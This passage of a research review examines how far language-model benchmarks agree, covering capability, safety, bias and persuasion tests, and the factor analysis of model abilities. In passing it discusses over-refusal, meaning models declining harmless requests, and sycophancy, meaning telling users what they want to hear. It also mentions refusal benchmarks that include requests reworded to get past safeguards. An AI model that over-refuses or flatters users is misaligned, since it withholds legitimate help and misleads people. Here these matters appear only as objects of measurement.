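Noise probably explains some of this, but Perlitz and colleagues used the published scores without estimating their reliability, so they could not separate noise from a real difference in what the benchmarks measure.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covers more recent models in *benchmark correlations* and finds a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. For normally distributed scores, this corresponds to a tau of about 0.54, close to the 0.52 that Zhang and colleagues found when they tested models without further training. Some of Epoch's benchmark pairs have only five models in common, and Epoch warns that the range of models matters a great deal. One of its measures, METR's time horizon, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete and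 covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, by contrast, covers only models released since December 2024. In *benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch adds that wide time ranges help explain some high correlations on benchmarks where current models do differ.

### A standard procedure

To make results comparable, Perlitz and colleagues recommend a fixed procedure:

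- Combine all suitable reference benchmarks into one ranking. On each benchmark, work out how often each model beats the others, then average these win rates.
- Use at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range of sizes, designs and training methods.
- Report agreement for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models as well, so that readers can see whether the benchmarks still agree about similar models.
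- Judge the result against other benchmarks' agreement with the same reference, and not against a fixed threshold.

For the last step, they use a z-score:

z = (the benchmark's agreement − average agreement of the other benchmarks) / standard deviation of the others' agreement

A benchmark counts as agreeing with the reference if its agreement score is above a cutoff set one standard deviation below the other benchmarks' average (z > −1). For example, if the other benchmarks' scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a new benchmark must score above 0.60.

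Perlitz and colleagues measured how much the results of agreement tests varied when the tests were repeated. The standard deviation was 0.31 when the reference, threshold and models were chosen arbitrarily. The combined reference or the relative threshold alone reduced it to 0.23, and better sampling of models alone reduced it to 0.20. Using all three reduced it to 0.10.

This makes the answer more repeatable, but not necessarily right for a particular reader. Sampling models at random from the whole range gives a correlation that is stable but too optimistic for someone choosing among the best few, so the results for neighbouring models are essential. The relative threshold can also pass a benchmark that agrees poorly with the reference. If the other benchmarks' agreement with the reference averages only 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.15, a new one passes at 0.16, although it orders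 42 per cent of model pairs the opposite way. If agreement scores were normally distributed, about 84 per cent of benchmarks would pass however low the average was.

*Benchmark^2* (2026) uses fixed thresholds instead. It averages a benchmark's tau with each of the others in its field, and calls an average above 0.7 high and one below 0.4 low. These labels are easier to understand, but the same benchmark could be "high" on a wide range of models and "low" on a narrow one.

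### The strongest models of 2026

Few published comparisons cover current models, and most change the scoring or the kind of task as well as the questions. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models on 100 programming tasks. Experienced engineers wrote each task as a request to change a large existing codebase, and a grader gave partial credit. The closest existing benchmark, DeepSWE, grades 113 original tasks as pass or fail. Claude Opus 5.5 came first and GPT-6 Astra second on both benchmarks, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came third on DeepSWE and sixth on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

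That change in rank means little by itself. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the top three models on DeepSWE scored within 0.9 points of one another, at around 72 per cent. With 113 tasks, the standard error of such a score can be as much as 4 points, which is too large to rank these four models reliably. But DeepSeek's model trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by less than a point on one benchmark and by 34.8 points on the other, a difference far larger than sampling error could produce.

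Vrdoljak and colleagues call their comparison indicative, because the scoring, the tasks and the software that connects a model to its tools all differ. They also selected tasks that were difficult for current leading models, which resembles the filtering that Bowman and Dahl opposed. Partial credit doesn't explain the gap, because Claude Opus 5.5 produced fully correct solutions in 26.6 per cent of its attempts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 3.0 per cent.

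*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, by Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), is a better-controlled comparison of nine published persuasion tests, all run on the same 15 models. It also measures each test's reliability. In one test, the model tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat. In another, it plays a con artist asking for money. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of the eight reliable tests was 0.25, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.50 reflecting uncertainty from the choice of models. Correcting for noise raised the average only to 0.29.

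The average was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines, most of them small, and 0.00 among the five leading models. Five models are too few to show how such tests rank leading models in general, but the pattern fits what Perlitz and colleagues found. The tests mostly agreed that the smallest models were the least persuasive, but disagreed about how to rank the others.

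Some of the disagreement came from models declining to do the task. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which it had to trick another model into saying a codeword, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. Leaving out refusals and empty answers raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. In another test, models had to argue for a false claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. When it did argue as asked, it convinced the other model 91 per cent of the time, compared with a median of 63 per cent across models. Counting only paragraphs that supported the false claim raised this test's average correlation with the others from −0.26 to 0.38. A low score can therefore reflect either inability or unwillingness to persuade, in proportions that differ between tests. Honest persuasion and manipulation may also be separate properties, since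 the tests of honest persuasion agreed much better with one another.

Scoring rules may have had a similar effect in cybersecurity. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, which both test models on rating the severity of software vulnerabilities and identifying attackers. On the same ten models, tau was 0.29 for severity rating and 0.24 for attacker identification. The benchmarks differ in how they extract a model's answer, treat alternative names for an attacker and award points. With only ten models, though, each tau has a standard error of about 0.25, so the true agreement could be moderate or absent.

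*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 models as graders of other models' answers. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks of grading, and ten models' ranks differed by at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and nineteenth on JudgeBench. Scores spanned 13.5 points on MT-Bench and 60.4 on JudgeBench, so small differences on MT-Bench could produce large changes in rank. The benchmarks also measure different things, since one tests whether the grader shares people's preferences and another whether it recognises correct answers.

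### What the items in a benchmark cover

Two benchmarks with the same label can contain quite different questions. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for searching benchmark questions by content instead of by label. A user describes an intended use, such as "solving puzzles", and a language model turns the description into three sample test questions in different formats. The tool then finds the most similar questions among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites, and a language model removes those that are clearly off topic.

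To see whether these items rank models in the same way as a dedicated test, Diddee and colleagues took uses for which such a test already existed and scored eight open models of modest size on both. They kept only uses where people had judged the retrieved items at least partially relevant on average. Because a small set of items gives a noisy ranking, they also drew equally small random samples from the dedicated test. Their measure of disagreement was

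divergence = tau(sample of the dedicated test, whole dedicated test) − tau(retrieved items, sample of the dedicated test)

The retrieved items preserved the ranking for some uses, but for many others they agreed with the dedicated test far less than the random samples did, and sometimes the agreement was near zero or negative. The small number of items does not explain this difference, because two random samples of the same test usually agreed with each other about as well as a sample agreed with the whole test.

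Their most striking example concerns knowledge of Hinduism. Models at the top of the ranking on a dedicated multiple-choice test, part of the BIG-bench collection, could fall almost to the bottom on items from HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a passage. But the two sets of items require different abilities. One question in the dedicated test asks which gods are associated with a flying elephant, while one retrieved HellaSwag item asks for the continuation of an article on how to learn about ancient Hinduism. A model could choose a sensible continuation without knowing anything about Hindu gods. In Bowman and Dahl's terms these are two tasks, so the example doesn't contradict their claim, though it does show the risk of trusting labels.

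Diddee and colleagues' scoring method might also have lowered the agreement with the dedicated test. They wrote five descriptions of each use and, according to their appendix, scored each model on the set of retrieved items where it did best, so two models could have been scored on different items.

Diddee and colleagues also used the tool to find large gaps in coverage. When they searched for items on writing a function in Python, a language model judged 87 per cent of the results fully relevant, compared with 10 per cent for the programming language Go. Two coding benchmarks may agree well because both mostly test Python, but still provide little evidence about which model writes better Go. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* sorted the items of 54 benchmarks by subject, skill and format, and found that benchmarks with similar aims could differ substantially in their contents. Weighting the same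 items differently could change model rankings, as one would expect if the ability has several partly separate parts.

### Models with shared data and ancestry

All these correlations treat each model as a separate observation, but many models are closely related. Developers release several sizes of one model, build new versions on old ones, and train on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 60 per cent, against 33 per cent by chance.

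Even unrelated models would share more errors than chance predicts, because some wrong answers would tempt anyone. But shared ancestry clearly mattered too, since models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

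These studies do not show how far such dependence distorts a correlation between two benchmarks, but a simple calculation gives an idea. Suppose two tests are unrelated, and n models come in families of m. Let the scores of two models from the same family correlate a on the first test and b on the second. The correlation between the tests then varies by chance about as much as it would with

n / (1 + (m − 1)·a·b)

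unrelated models. Sixty models in six families of ten, with a and b both 0.8, are worth about nine. The standard error of a correlation near zero rises from 0.13 to 0.34, so two unrelated tests could easily appear to agree or disagree moderately.

Drawing models at random, as Perlitz and colleagues recommend, does not solve this, because a random draw from a pool of related models still contains related models. If one developer adds multiple-choice practice to its training data, that decision can raise a whole family's scores on one test, and its effect enters the correlation once for every model in the family. Analysts could take one model from each family, but they would often have too few left. The pool is also not a random sample of models, since it includes only those that someone chose to test on both benchmarks.

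## Tests of the same concept compared with tests of different concepts

Desai and colleagues adapted Campbell and Fiske's matrix to 56 benchmarks and ran 53 models on them to test whether benchmarks of the same concept agree more closely than benchmarks of different concepts. They estimated the uncertainty in an average correlation by resampling whole model families, so that the four sizes of Falcon 3, for example, did not count as four independent observations.

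### Sorting the benchmarks

The open models in the study range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the closed ones include o1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study does not include the strongest models of 2026. Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities and 39 test safety. Because benchmark papers often describe their targets vaguely, Desai and colleagues gave each benchmark an "assigned concept". They used the label from HELM, a large earlier evaluation project, if there was one. For the rest, they collected the phrases that each benchmark's creators had used and grouped similar ones. For example, SG-Bench has a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and Aegis is a "content safety dataset", so they assigned both to safety detection.

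| Assigned concept | What one of its benchmarks tests |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Solving school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) |
| Knowledge | Answering medical exam questions (MedQA) |
| Comprehension | Answering questions about a story (NarrativeQA) |
| Summarisation | Condensing a document (XSum) |
| Refusal | Declining harmful requests (HarmBench) |
| Over-refusal | Answering harmless requests that look harmful (XSTest) |
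| Safety detection | Recognising toxic comments (Civil Comments) |
| Bias | Answering questions without relying on stereotypes (BBQ) |
| Ethics | Judging whether an action is wrong (ETHICS) |
| Privacy | Not revealing people's email addresses (PersonalInfoLeak) |
| Unsafe behaviour | Knowledge that could help someone build weapons (WMDP) |

They dropped four benchmarks as saturated, because the best model led the median one by less than 5 per cent of the scale. They dropped another four because the scores depended too much on whether models followed the answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of models. They then averaged the correlations separately for pairs testing the same concept and pairs testing different concepts.

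They also compared answers to individual items, for the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. For this they used a simple model from psychometrics:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the AI model's level on a latent trait, and b is the item's difficulty. An AI model whose level equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance, and one that is a unit higher has a 73 per cent chance. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them in two ways. One gave each AI model a single θ for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate θ for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. The gain from using two traits is

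ΔAUC = AUC with two traits − AUC with one trait

If the gain is near zero, a single trait describes the two benchmarks about as well as two.

### Capability benchmarks

Capability benchmarks with the same assigned concept ranked the models fairly consistently, as Bowman and Dahl would expect. However, benchmarks of different capabilities agreed just as well. With summarisation excluded because it stood apart from the rest, the average correlation was no higher within a capability concept than between concepts, to two decimal places. The item-level results are similar. Using two traits raised AUC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks, and 0.011 for pairs with one of each. Separate traits therefore improved AUC less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks.

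Desai and colleagues infer that these benchmarks may not measure distinguishable concepts. Reasoning and knowledge could still be different things, because the models differ so much in size that differences in overall strength can hide differences between abilities. Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern after giving 61 models equal training. A developer who sees a large gain on one reasoning benchmark can reasonably expect a gain on another, and has about as much reason to expect one on a knowledge benchmark.

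### Safety benchmarks

Benchmarks of the same safety concept agreed much less than benchmarks of the same capability concept, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. Using two traits raised AUC by 0.032 for safety concepts, compared with 0.012 for capability concepts. Among benchmarks of refusal, safety detection and bias, correlations varied widely and were often near or below zero. The gap in correlation between capability and safety was 0.21 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among the 26 released later, so old, weak models do not explain it.

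One reason may be that the labels cover very different tests. The refusal group includes plain harmful requests, requests reworded to get past a model's safeguards, and requests in German, French and Spanish. In the privacy group, one benchmark compares a model's ratings of how sensitive information is with people's ratings, and another checks whether the model gives out an email address. A model could do well on the first because it understands privacy and on the second because it never learned the addresses.

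The tests grouped under unsafe behaviour are even less closely related. They include WMDP's questions about biological, chemical and computer security, a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a test of attitudes linked to advanced AI risks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Its low score therefore reflects refusals at least as much as a lack of knowledge, whereas a very small model may score low only because it can't answer the questions correctly.

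Desai and colleagues point out that many safety concepts may have several dimensions, and that what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user, the environment and the applicable norms. They do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly built. Tests of a concept with several dimensions may disagree with one another and still measure it well, as with the Apgar score for newborns. This defence is plausible for privacy or bias, but it also means that a good result on one such test is little evidence of how a system will do on the others.

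In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 35.2 per cent of benchmark papers compared the new benchmark with others of similar phenomena. The review also found that 47.8 per cent of the definitions that papers gave for their targets were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested targets, such as "harmlessness".

The clearest disagreement is between tests of refusal and tests of over-refusal. Suppose one model declines 95 of 100 dangerous requests and 40 of 100 harmless ones, while another declines 70 of the dangerous requests and 5 of the harmless ones. The first does better on refusal and the second on over-refusal. The real models tended to show this trade-off, with scores on the two kinds of test correlating at −0.42 on average, where higher scores mean better behaviour on both. Someone who calls both "safety benchmarks" and expects a high rank on one to carry over to the other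 will usually be wrong.

Researchers created over-refusal tests to catch a failure that refusal tests miss, so disagreement between the two is a sign that the tests work. Using two traits instead of one also raised AUC by 0.062 for pairs of refusal and over-refusal tests, more than for any other pairing of concepts. This gain is weaker evidence for two traits than it seems, because the one-trait model assumes that a higher θ raises scores on both tests. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores on privacy and unsafe behaviour for this reason before comparing them with capability scores. Without a similar reversal here, a single trait that raises one score and lowers the other, such as readiness to refuse, could produce the same gain.

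Sycophancy tests also give differing results. *PARROT* (2025) reports that Syco-bench has four tests of sycophancy: taking the user's side in a dispute, mirroring the user's views, judging an idea by whose it is, and going along with delusions. Any two of the tests correlate below 0.3, so they share less than 9 per cent of their variation. *PARROT* suggests that there are several kinds of sycophancy, or that the tests miss some of it.

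Tests of the same concept can also define it differently. SycEval, which *PARROT* also describes, challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions and counts every changed answer, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The overall rate was about 58 per cent, and most of the changes were to the right answer. A test that counted only changes from right to wrong could easily rank models differently.

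*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), however, found a coherent concept with three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. A chatbot prompted to be highly sycophantic scored higher on the scale than one prompted to be less so, which supports its validity. This need not contradict the Syco-bench result, because the scale measures how people perceive a chatbot, while Syco-bench measures what models do in four situations. Correlations also tend to be higher when the same people make all the ratings on one questionnaire, as happened when schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty.

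### What bias benchmarks measure

Desai and colleagues also checked whether particular benchmarks had the right label. For each one, they calculated

relabelling statistic = average correlation with benchmarks of another concept − average correlation with the other benchmarks of its own concept

The statistic uses the absolute values of the correlations, so a strong negative relation counts as much as a strong positive one. A value above zero means that the benchmark is closer to the other concept than to its own.

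BBQ is a widely used bias benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social situations. Its accuracy score was closer to reasoning than to bias, with a statistic of 0.15 and a 95 per cent interval of 0.07 to 0.23. The paper's sample item shows why this might happen. Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right choice is "not answerable", because the passage doesn't include this information. A model with the stereotype that men are stronger might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. As models get better at recognizing unanswerable questions, their accuracy rises, even if their stereotypes remain.

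The statistic does not show that BBQ measures only reasoning, because it would also be positive if BBQ correlated moderately with reasoning tests while the bias tests hardly agreed with one another, as was often the case. BBQ also has a separate bias score, but companies more often report accuracy. Desai and colleagues list the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026 as cases where BBQ accuracy was the only bias measure reported.

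A model might also do well on items like the one about the gym by habitually avoiding an answer. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that the question settings in bias benchmarks often lead models to choose evasive answers, whatever the context. Llama2-7B-Chat was highly accurate at identifying bias in BBQ but also labelled more than 90 per cent of unbiased content as biased.

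A different problem affects a fairness test in the DecodingTrust collection, in which the model is given a person's race, gender, age, education and other attributes and must predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score depends on the gap between groups in the share of "yes" answers, which is 15 points if a model answers yes for 40 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women. A model with accurate knowledge of how unequal incomes have been may make more accurate predictions with a larger gap, and so get a worse fairness score. The test was closer to knowledge than to bias, with a statistic of 0.14, and it correlated negatively with knowledge tests. By contrast, the over-refusal test OR-Bench clearly belonged with the other over-refusal tests, with statistics between −0.62 and −0.52 for three capability concepts.

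Some bias tests may give conflicting results because they define fairness differently. The DecodingTrust test penalises any gap between groups, while another test in the study rewards models for treating groups differently where the context calls for it. However, according to the published list of prompts, Desai and colleagues ran that second test with an instruction to ignore all protected characteristics. The instruction works against the ability the test is meant to measure and may have lowered its agreement with other tests.

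In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) also found that widely used methods for measuring bias ranked the same models differently. Anyone who claims that one model is less biased than another therefore needs to specify the method used.

### Bias inside a model and bias in its applications

Researchers had met this problem several years earlier, when many of them measured bias inside a model instead of in its answers. Language systems of the time often relied on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. The usual measure of bias in embeddings was the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For a word w, and two sets of words such as career words and family words, it calculates

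s(w) = average similarity of w to career words − average similarity of w to family words

It then adds up s(w) over a list of male words, subtracts the sum over a list of female words, and divides by a standard deviation. A positive result means the male words are more closely associated with careers than the female words are. Such measures are called intrinsic. Extrinsic measures test whether an application that uses the embeddings serves some groups worse than others.

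Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found no earlier research confirming that a lower WEAT score leads to fairer applications, although they counted 34 papers from 2020 alone that used WEAT or its extension to sentences. They trained embeddings with two standard methods, word2vec and fastText. They then made the embeddings more or less biased, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. Finally, they built an application on each version and measured its bias, which directly tests whether an improvement in the WEAT score carries over to the application.

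One application decided which person a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", such a system may wrongly link "she" to the nurse, but correctly choose the farmer when the pronoun is "he". The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

For pronouns, WEAT and application bias had a moderate positive correlation with word2vec and no significant correlation with fastText. For English hate speech, lower WEAT bias went with a smaller gap between groups in the share of hate speech detected when the researchers moved the word vectors after training, but with a larger gap when they removed sentences before training. For bias against women in the Spanish tweets, WEAT and application bias had no positive correlation in any condition. Across hundreds of trained models, no relationship held in every case, and the researchers advised measuring bias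 in the application itself.

The pronoun task may have agreed better with WEAT because both concern men, women and occupations. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) followed up this idea by taking WEAT's words from the application tests. The correlations with the pronoun test, WinoBias, were then moderate to high, but those with hate speech detection remained near zero. Even where WEAT was 0, the pronoun system's F1 score differed by about 0.1, so a developer who relied on WEAT alone would have missed that bias.

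Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, asked the same question about 19 language models such as BERT and GPT-2, which represent a word differently in each context. For each measure, they calculated how much a model's scores varied between groups, then correlated this variation across models. Pairing two intrinsic measures with four application measures for each of three kinds of group (gender, race and religion) gave 24 correlations. These ranged from −0.58 to 0.73 and averaged 0.01.

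CEAT, the intrinsic measure that Cao and colleagues examined most closely, originally compared how strongly groups were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. Three of the application measures concerned toxicity, which is not quite the same as unpleasantness, so they recalculated CEAT with toxic and non-toxic words. The table averages the published correlations over gender, race and religion.

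| Words used in CEAT | Correlation with three toxicity measures | Correlation with a sentiment measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and unpleasant | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxic and non-toxic | 0.39 | −0.09 |

When CEAT used a list of toxic words, it agreed better with the toxicity measures but no better with the sentiment measure. Convergent and discriminant validity would predict this pattern, but each correlation rests on at most 19 models, and most of the correlations with the new word list were not statistically significant. Other adjustments had less effect. On stereotypes about race, comparing only the groups that both tests covered raised one correlation from −0.08 to 0.19 and another from −0.18 to 0.08, but none of these four values differs reliably from zero.

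Two measures can also agree more closely just because they use the same material. Earlier research found that an intrinsic measure of gender bias correlated strongly with several application measures, but it took them all from the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the test with the intrinsic measure taken from a different dataset, and the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025). Measures that share words or texts are more likely to concern the same bias, but they also share the peculiarities of those words or texts. Finding out which of these explains the agreement would require several independent datasets about the same bias.

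Intrinsic measures also disagreed with one another. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) examined the short sentence frames, such as "This is the ..." and "The ... is a person", into which researchers insert a word before measuring its associations. Researchers had assumed that these frames added no meaning of their own. Delobelle and colleagues drew 20 random sets of ten occupations and measured gender bias in each set with each frame. Interchangeable frames should have ranked the sets alike, but many correlations between frames were weak and some were negative. Even "There is the ..." and "The ... is there", which contain the same words, had a slightly negative correlation.

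Results were more stable when the researchers used the model's representation of the inserted word rather than of the whole sentence. They also compared intrinsic bias measures with bias in an application that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. Some measures correlated strongly with this bias and others hardly at all, but the comparison included only five models, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

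Another possibility is that intrinsic and extrinsic measures concern different properties. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, distinguished associations between groups and value-laden words from whether a system works equally well for everyone. They used a thought experiment to show that the two can be entirely independent, and found no correlation between them across widely used language models. If they are right, the low correlations are to be expected even when the measures are valid, and it was a mistake to treat a change in associations as evidence about fairness in use. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of measurements that depend on context.

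### Format, scoring and test set-up

Agreement between test scores can depend more on how the questions are asked and scored than on the concept the tests are named for. Several bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree better than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the opposite. Scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated 0.72 higher, on average, than scores for the same group on different benchmarks. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average correlation between benchmarks for the same group must have been 0.28 or less. A general tendency to treat groups unequally is unlikely to explain this gap, because it should have produced agreement across benchmarks too.

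They also estimated the effects of format and concept together, using the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They divided these benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference, and free answers graded by a language model. They then used a regression to predict each pair's correlation from whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format. Sharing a format raised the predicted correlation by 0.275, and sharing a concept raised it by 0.138. With only two formats, graded by a language model or not, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept fell to −0.058.

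The evidence for the two-category result is narrow, because every pair of benchmarks that shares a concept but differs in format includes the same test, SG-Bench's multiple-choice test of refusal. The other nine refusal benchmarks in this set use a language model as judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. The SG-Bench test did group with capability benchmarks, and its correlation with LSAT, a test of analytical reasoning, was 0.50. However, Bowman and Dahl count the input-output format as part of the task, so choosing between two options is also a different task from replying to a request. In the item-level results for the SG-Bench test and LSAT, using two traits raised AUC by 0.030, well above the average of 0.012 within capability concepts, so the two tests may rank models similarly without measuring the same trait.

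The choice of judge seems to matter less. When the researchers replaced the default judge, Qwen3-30B, with Llama-3.3-70B on four benchmarks, all their main correlation results held. They had no verdicts from a second judge for the benchmarks that come with their own specialised judges.

Results can change even when the items stay the same. Desai and colleagues were able to compare their scores with HELM's on 14 benchmarks, but for only three models. HELM had shown the models a few worked examples before each question, while Desai and colleagues had shown none. The average Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on the other four, which they excluded. The second figure is low partly because they chose to exclude benchmarks where the two projects ranked the models differently, and three models is a very small sample. But the models' answers confirm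 that format was a problem. The bAbI prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items required a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 of the 53 models tested scored zero on all 52.

Sampling settings can have a similar effect. A "temperature" setting controls how often a language model picks less likely words. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 complete five prompts 100 times each and used a classifier to judge the tone. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of negative completions from 4.6 to 15.6 per cent. A bias score based on tone could therefore change even if the model stayed the same.

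## General ability, and forecasts of results on unseen tests

Two reading benchmarks may rank models similarly because both measure reading, or because scores on both depend on general ability. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks of different concepts agreed as closely as those of the same concept, which suggests that general ability explains much of the agreement. To find out how much, researchers can control for general ability and measure the correlation that remains.

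### Removing overall strength from a correlation

Factor analysis starts with a table of correlations. Suppose many models take two reading tests, one mathematics test and one history test, with these invented results.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 2 | 0.80 | | |
| Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.64 | |
| History | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The analysis estimates a hidden quantity, called a factor, that could account for as much of this table as possible. A test's loading on the factor is, here, its correlation with the factor. If two tests were related only through the factor, their correlation would be the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for all four tests therefore reproduce every 0.64 in the table (0.8 × 0.8). This is called a general factor because every test loads on it.

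The general factor explains every correlation except for 0.16 of the 0.80 between the two reading tests. Another factor, on which each reading test loads 0.4, explains the remaining 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4). The general factor accounts for four fifths of the correlation between the reading tests, and whatever is special to reading accounts for one fifth. Real data never fit this neatly. Software finds the loadings that fit best, while researchers choose how many factors to keep and what to call them.

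A partial correlation gives the same information for a single pair of tests. It estimates how closely the two would correlate among models of equal general ability. If r12 is the correlation between the tests, and r1G and r2G are their correlations with general ability, then

partial correlation = (r12 − r1G·r2G) / √((1 − r1G²)(1 − r2G²))

For the two reading tests, this is (0.80 − 0.64) / 0.36, or 0.44. Even if the tests' correlation with each other stays at 0.8, the result depends heavily on how strongly they correlate with general ability.

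| Correlation of each test with general ability | Correlation from general ability alone | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

A correlation of 0.8 could thus mean that two tests share a good deal besides general ability, or almost nothing.

This calculation needs a good measure of general ability, because a noisy one removes only part of general ability's effect. Suppose two tests share nothing except general ability, so that each correlates about 0.89 with it and the true partial correlation is zero. If the measure of general ability has a reliability of 0.8, each test correlates only 0.8 with that measure, and the partial correlation comes out at 0.44, the same as for the two tests that did have reading in common.

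The opposite error is also possible. If the general score is an average that includes several reading tests, subtracting it removes some reading ability too. A general factor also may not be a single ability. Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?* that high correlations across a whole set of tests fit several capabilities that improve together over time just as well as they fit one capability. For example, newer models may be better at both reading and mathematics because their developers worked on each.

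### How many abilities the scores reveal

Two early studies, both reviewed by Kearns, applied factor analysis to language models. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on tasks from HELM. The tasks correlated 0.56 on average, and the researchers described three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The comprehension factor explained the most shared variation, at 33 per cent, and correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count. BBQ, the bias benchmark, loaded on the reasoning factor alongside mathematics problems, which fits what Desai and colleagues found three years later. But the statistical fit was poor, as one might expect with so few models.

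Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, tried to fit a set of abilities from a theory of human intelligence to the scores of 591 models, but could not get an acceptable fit. The scores did fit a general factor, which accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation, plus a second factor that mixed reading and writing with specialised knowledge. This result supports Freiesleben's caution that a theory of human abilities may need revision before it suits language models.

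In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) were more interested in forecasting. They used principal component analysis, which, like factor analysis, condenses many scores into a few. But it is meant to account for all the variation in the scores, including quirks of single tests, which factor analysis treats as error. Across 77 models and seven benchmarks, the first component explained about 80 per cent of the variation and the first three explained 96.7 per cent. Ruan and colleagues used these components, with results from weaker models only, to forecast how stronger models would do on complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks. According to Kearns, their forecasts were more accurate than those based on parameter count or training compute.

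The number of factors depends partly on the rule for keeping them. In Zhu's data on twelve benchmarks, one standard rule kept a single factor and another kept four. Zhu also cites a 2026 study that found eight factors in 60 models' results on 44 benchmarks. A count of factors is therefore weak evidence about how many abilities models have.

Kearns suspected that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for model size, and built a "structured capabilities model" to test this. In outline, it is

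ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed test score = sum of (loading × ability) + error

The transformation allows for the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow as models grow, from chance to a ceiling. The remainder lets two models of the same size differ in ability. Kearns fitted this statistical model to results for 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects.

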